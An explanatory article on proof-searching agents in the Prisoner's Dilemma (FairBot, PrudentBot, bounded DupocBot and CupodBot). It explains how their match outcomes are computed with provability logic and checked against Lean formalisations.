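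## What can be checked in agents that search for proofs about each other?

Agents that search for proofs about each other are unusual because their ideal versions are easier to check than their limited ones. A short program can work out exactly what the ideal agents do. The outcomes of some matches between agents with limited searches are still unknown, even though a computer could in principle run those agents.

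Two agents play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each gains by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each reads the other's source code before choosing. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. FairBot cooperates exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot.

### Löb's theorem and PrudentBot

When FairBot meets its copy, each searches for a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates only if it finds one. The search looks hopeless because a proof of cooperation seems to need a proof that there is a proof, and so on forever. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report putting a version of this problem to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. About 95 per cent guessed that the search fails and both agents defect.

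Löb's theorem implies the opposite. By the theorem, if arithmetic can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" for some statement, it can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If it has a proof, each FairBot finds that the other provably cooperates, so both cooperate. This implication can be proved in arithmetic from the code of the two programs, so the theorem applies. The statement therefore has a proof, and both FairBots cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages.

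FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, although defecting would earn more. To fix this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if two proofs exist. Peano arithmetic (PA) must prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and a slightly stronger system, PA+1, must prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent.

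### Reading the outcome off a chain of worlds

FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, meaning their actions depend only on which statements about the opponent's actions are provable. These statements can be about the opponent's action against the agent itself or against simpler agents such as DefectBot. Provability logic, which has a symbol for "it is provable that", determines the outcome of every match between modal agents.

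The calculation uses an endless chain of imaginary worlds, numbered from 0. In each world, a statement counts as provable if it is true in every earlier world, and the agents act on that basis. An agent's real action is the one it settles on as the numbers rise.

When FairBot plays against its copy, both agents cooperate in world 0, because that world has no earlier worlds and so every statement counts as provable there. In world 1, cooperation counts as provable because it happened in world 0, so both cooperate again. The same happens in every later world, and the real outcome is mutual cooperation.

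Against DefectBot, FairBot also cooperates in world 0, where even "DefectBot cooperates" counts as provable. But DefectBot defects in world 0, so from world 1 onwards that statement no longer counts as provable and FairBot defects. FairBot's real action is therefore to defect.

World 0 stands for the possibility that PA is inconsistent and so proves everything. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't rule this out if it is consistent, so it can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, although FairBot does. PA+1 can prove it because its extra axiom excludes world 0. PrudentBot's second search therefore uses PA+1.

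| Agent and opponent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Real action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against itself | C | C | C | C | Cooperate |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | Defect |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C | Cooperate |
| PrudentBot against itself | C | C | C | C | Cooperate |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D | Defect |
| PrudentBot with PA in both searches, against itself | C | D | D | D | Defect |

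The last row shows a likely bug. A programmer who uses PA for both searches gets an agent that no longer cooperates with itself.

Once a statement stops counting as provable, it doesn't count as provable in any later world. If the calculation involves ten statements of the form "it is provable that …", including nested ones and those from side matches, at most ten changes can occur. The pattern is therefore final by world 10, and the calculation can safely stop there.

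A program that stops as soon as the actions repeat can report the wrong action. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of slow agents called WaitFairBot, each with a number K. Against CooperateBot, the agent with K = 10 defects in worlds 0 to 10 and cooperates from world 11 onwards, so a program that stopped after a few identical worlds would report defection instead of cooperation.

### Comparing an evaluator with proofs

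Barasz and colleagues checked their results with a program that two of them wrote. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) describes a Haskell program that efficiently calculates the actions of agents that search for proofs about each other. Provability logic is hard to decide in general, but according to *A primer on provability logic*, an online introduction, the program was fast enough to verify the paper's examples.

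A tester can compare the whole pattern of actions, not just the final one, with published proofs. If PA proves what an agent does, the action must be the same in every world. A proof in PA+1 allows an exception in world 0, and a proof in PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, allows exceptions in worlds 0 and 1. Barasz and colleagues' proof in PA+2 that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot agrees with the table. An evaluator that gave C, D, D, D for this match would have a bug, even though its final action would be correct.

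A disagreement between the program and a theorem can also reveal a mistake in the proof. This happened when researchers extended the program to another kind of agent and its output contradicted a result they had proved on a whiteboard.

Formulas are easy to misread. Arbital's *Modal combat*, an online article, gives PrudentBot's formula as

PB(x) ↔ □[x(PB) ∧ ¬□⊥ → ¬x(DB)],

where □ means "it is provable that" and ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. By the usual convention, "and" groups before "implies". Code that follows this convention would look for a proof that *if* the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and PA is consistent, the opponent defects against DefectBot. DefectBot never cooperates, so for DefectBot this conditional is trivially true, and the program cooperates with it. The formula needs brackets around everything after the "and". A single match against DefectBot exposes the mistake.

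Detecting other mistakes requires a better choice of opponents. A comment under the online post *Is there only one FairBot?* describes an agent that cooperates if it is provable that it is provable that the opponent cooperates. This agent takes the same actions as FairBot against CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and a copy of itself. PrudentBot, however, cooperates with FairBot but defects against this agent. A test suite without PrudentBot would therefore miss the mistake of typing □ twice.

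The chain can also expose a flawed design. In the comments under *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, the post's author proposes a prudent agent that doesn't refer to DefectBot. It looks for proofs that the opponent would cooperate if the agent provably cooperates, and would defect if the agent provably defects. The author later decided that the design seemed to fail against FairBot. In world 0 there is a "proof" that the agent defects, yet FairBot cooperates, so the second condition fails from world 1 onwards.

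One could use a proof assistant to prove that an evaluator is correct for every pair of modal agents. FormalizedFormalLogic's *ProvabilityLogic* is a Lean library about provability logic. ModalAgents, a Lean library that A. M. Berns released in 2026, formalises the agents of Barasz and colleagues with unlimited proofs. ModalAgents has no evaluator, so someone would have to write one and prove it agrees with the library's theorems.

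### When the search has a limit

Critch and colleagues study agents that look for a proof among all strings of up to k characters. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is another name for the bounded FairBot. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects.

Changing k, the limit on proof length, can reverse an agent's action. With a limit of 10 characters, CupodBot cooperates with DefectBot because no proof about DefectBot is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof that DefectBot defects, so it defects too.

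| Match | Very small budget | Sufficiently large budget |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot against itself | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| CupodBot against itself | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| CupodBot against DefectBot | CupodBot cooperates | CupodBot defects |

The second column follows from the agents' default actions. The first two entries in the last column follow from the bounded version of Löb's theorem in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. If a toy implementation gives up after a brief search, CupodBot will seem to cooperate with copies of itself and DupocBot will seem not to. The theorems imply the opposite for large search budgets.

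Running a literal implementation for longer doesn't solve this problem. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are about 3.6 × 10^29 strings of up to 20 characters, and checking them at a billion per second would take about 11 trillion years. A useful proof is much longer than 20 characters, since it has to refer to both programs.

Critch and colleagues point out that the order of the search doesn't affect the result. If the program tries the proof of mutual cooperation first, both copies of DupocBot finish in a fraction of a second. This shortcut is legitimate because the program still checks the proof before it acts. Critch and colleagues conjectured that a version with a clever search could run on an ordinary computer, and left building one as an open problem.

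If such a search finds a proof that passes the checker and fits the budget, the exhaustive search would succeed too, but if it gives up, a proof may still exist. A toy DupocBot should therefore return "cooperate" when it finds a proof, "defect" when it has been shown that no proof fits the budget, and "unknown" otherwise.

Some properties hold at every budget and are easy to test, because a single match can show that an implementation violates them. If their proof systems prove only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, and CupodBot never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it.

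### A concrete proof system in Lean

Critch and colleagues proved their theorems for an unspecified proof system that meets certain efficiency assumptions. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines a particular system and formalises it in Lean. The system adds two symbols to PA, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol equals 0 and the other equals 1, without fixing which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

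The formalisation has about 159,000 lines and took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements, and AI agents wrote most of the Lean code. A reader who trusts Lean and the underlying logic library has to check ten definitions, including those of proof length, bounded provability and what it means for a program to play an action. The proofs use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

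About 96,000 of the lines prove one fact that the bounded Löb theorem needs: if a statement has a short proof, the system also has a reasonably short proof that such a proof exists. Critch and colleagues assumed that the length of the second proof grows in proportion to the length of the first. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, in which the second length is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the first. This is enough because the argument applies the bound only to proofs whose length is at most a power of log k.

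However, it is enough only for very large k. Even if those proofs had just log₂ k symbols, (log₂ k)^16 would exceed k for every budget k from 3 to about 3 × 10^32. DupocBot may well start cooperating with its copy at a much smaller budget, but this argument wouldn't prove that it does.

Duclaux and colleagues define a search in Lean by whether a proof exists within the budget. They prove what each agent does without carrying out the searches or running the matches. Some of their theorems hold at every budget. Others hold for all sufficiently large budgets, but the proofs don't calculate how large, so a programmer who sets the budget k to 10,000 can't look up whether one of these theorems applies.

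#### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates. They considered an argument from symmetry, since the two agents are mirror images, but found a gap. The proof checker inside the agents is not symmetric between cooperation and defection, so a proof about cooperation might be longer than the matching proof about defection.

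The new system closes the gap because its axioms treat the two action symbols the same way. Swapping the symbols throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The names of programs inside the proof also have to change correctly under the swap, and Duclaux and colleagues construct them so that they do.

Suppose DupocBot found a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. Swapping the actions turns this into an equally long proof that DupocBot defects against CupodBot, which is what CupodBot looks for. CupodBot would find it and defect, so DupocBot's proof would have a false conclusion. The system proves only true statements, so DupocBot can't find such a proof, and by symmetry CupodBot finds none either. At every budget, both therefore take their default actions, with DupocBot defecting and CupodBot cooperating, as conjectured.

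The chain of worlds gives the same answer for the unlimited versions. In world 0, FairBot cooperates and its mirror image defects. From world 1 onwards, FairBot defects and its mirror image cooperates.

The theorem covers this proof system and may not cover others. A toy implementation that codes "cooperate" as 1 and "defect" as 0 loses the exact symmetry between the two actions, so the argument doesn't apply to it. If an implementation does use this system, you can property-test the symmetry by swapping the two actions everywhere in both programs and checking that the outcome swaps too.

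#### An exercise with the wrong answer

Critch and colleagues define another agent, DIMCID, which defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". One of their exercises, marked as easy, asks what DIMCID does against CooperateBot. They answer that both cooperate, which seems natural because CooperateBot never defects.

The mistake comes from reading "if" as a claim about cause and effect. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. Since CooperateBot always cooperates, "If DIMCID cooperates, CooperateBot defects" is true when DIMCID defects and false when it cooperates. So DIMCID defects against CooperateBot exactly when it finds a proof that it will defect. Löb's theorem covers self-fulfilling statements of this kind, so for large budgets the proof exists and DIMCID defects.

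Duclaux and colleagues prove that DIMCID defects against every opponent in this way, because any proof that it defects leads to a proof of the "if" statement. The result also settles one of the open problems from 2022, by showing that DupocBot and DIMCID defect against each other at large budgets.

An evaluator for the unlimited agents would have revealed the mistake. DIMCID defects against CooperateBot in world 0, where everything counts as provable. In world 1 its own defection counts as provable, so it defects again, and so on. A toy implementation with a limit of ten characters would have confirmed the wrong answer, because its DIMCID finds no proof and cooperates.

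### Matches that depend on an open question

Duclaux and colleagues determine the outcome of 69 of the 78 pairings in their main collection of 12 agents. Each of the other nine depends on whether a certain proof fits the budget, and the Lean theorem gives the outcome in either case.

One of the nine involves CupodTrollBot, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent is literally CupodBot. Against DupocBot, that search fails at every budget, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot has to prove that CupodTrollBot will cooperate, and the two have the same budget k, so it needs a proof of at most k symbols that a search through proofs of up to k symbols finds nothing. Both cooperate if such a proof exists; otherwise DupocBot defects.

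Whether DupocBot's proof fits within its budget is connected to an open question in logic. For any particular n, the system can prove that no proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction, since there are only finitely many cases to check. Nobody knows whether the proof of this statement can be as short as about n symbols. If DupocBot's proof fits, the answer is yes. Running the match can't feasibly settle the outcome, because the search would have to go through every string within the budget, which is large.

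The same question arises for PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues expected their theorems to carry over to bounded agents "with the right parameters". Duclaux and colleagues define a bounded PrudentBot that uses the same budget for both searches, but their theorems don't settle whether it cooperates with itself or with DupocBot. If the required proofs don't fit in that budget, it defects in both matches. The unlimited agent does the same if a programmer uses PA where the definition has PA+1. A bounded agent can't switch to a stronger system, so the only remedy is a larger budget.

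Where a table needs a definite entry, Duclaux and colleagues assume that the proofs don't fit, and they label the entries that rely on this assumption. Anyone who copies the tables into a test suite should keep the labels. Otherwise, the suite would reject an implementation that had found a proof assumed not to fit.

### Other formalisations

*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a paper from ICML 2026, also formalises agents with bounded searches in Lean. It includes handwritten proofs of the outcomes of all 45 pairings of nine programs. A pipeline of AI agents then proved 40 of the 45 again without help. Lean had already accepted the handwritten proofs, so the five failures don't cast doubt on those outcomes.

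| Formalisation | Proof length | What it offers a tester |
|---|---|---|
| Berns's ModalAgents | Unlimited | Theorems to compare with a chain-of-worlds evaluator |
| *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* | Limited | Outcomes for 45 pairings |
| Duclaux and colleagues | Limited, in a fully specified system | Outcomes for 69 pairings and conditional results for 9 |

A tester can test a toy implementation with a limited search by first running the match through an evaluator for the unlimited agents, then looking for a theorem about the bounded ones. If the evaluator and the theorem both predict cooperation but the toy defects, the tester can supply the missing proof directly, as Critch and colleagues suggest for DupocBot. If the toy then accepts the proof and cooperates, its search was too short. If it rejects a valid proof that fits the budget, the fault is in its proof checker or in the statement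 it is trying to prove.
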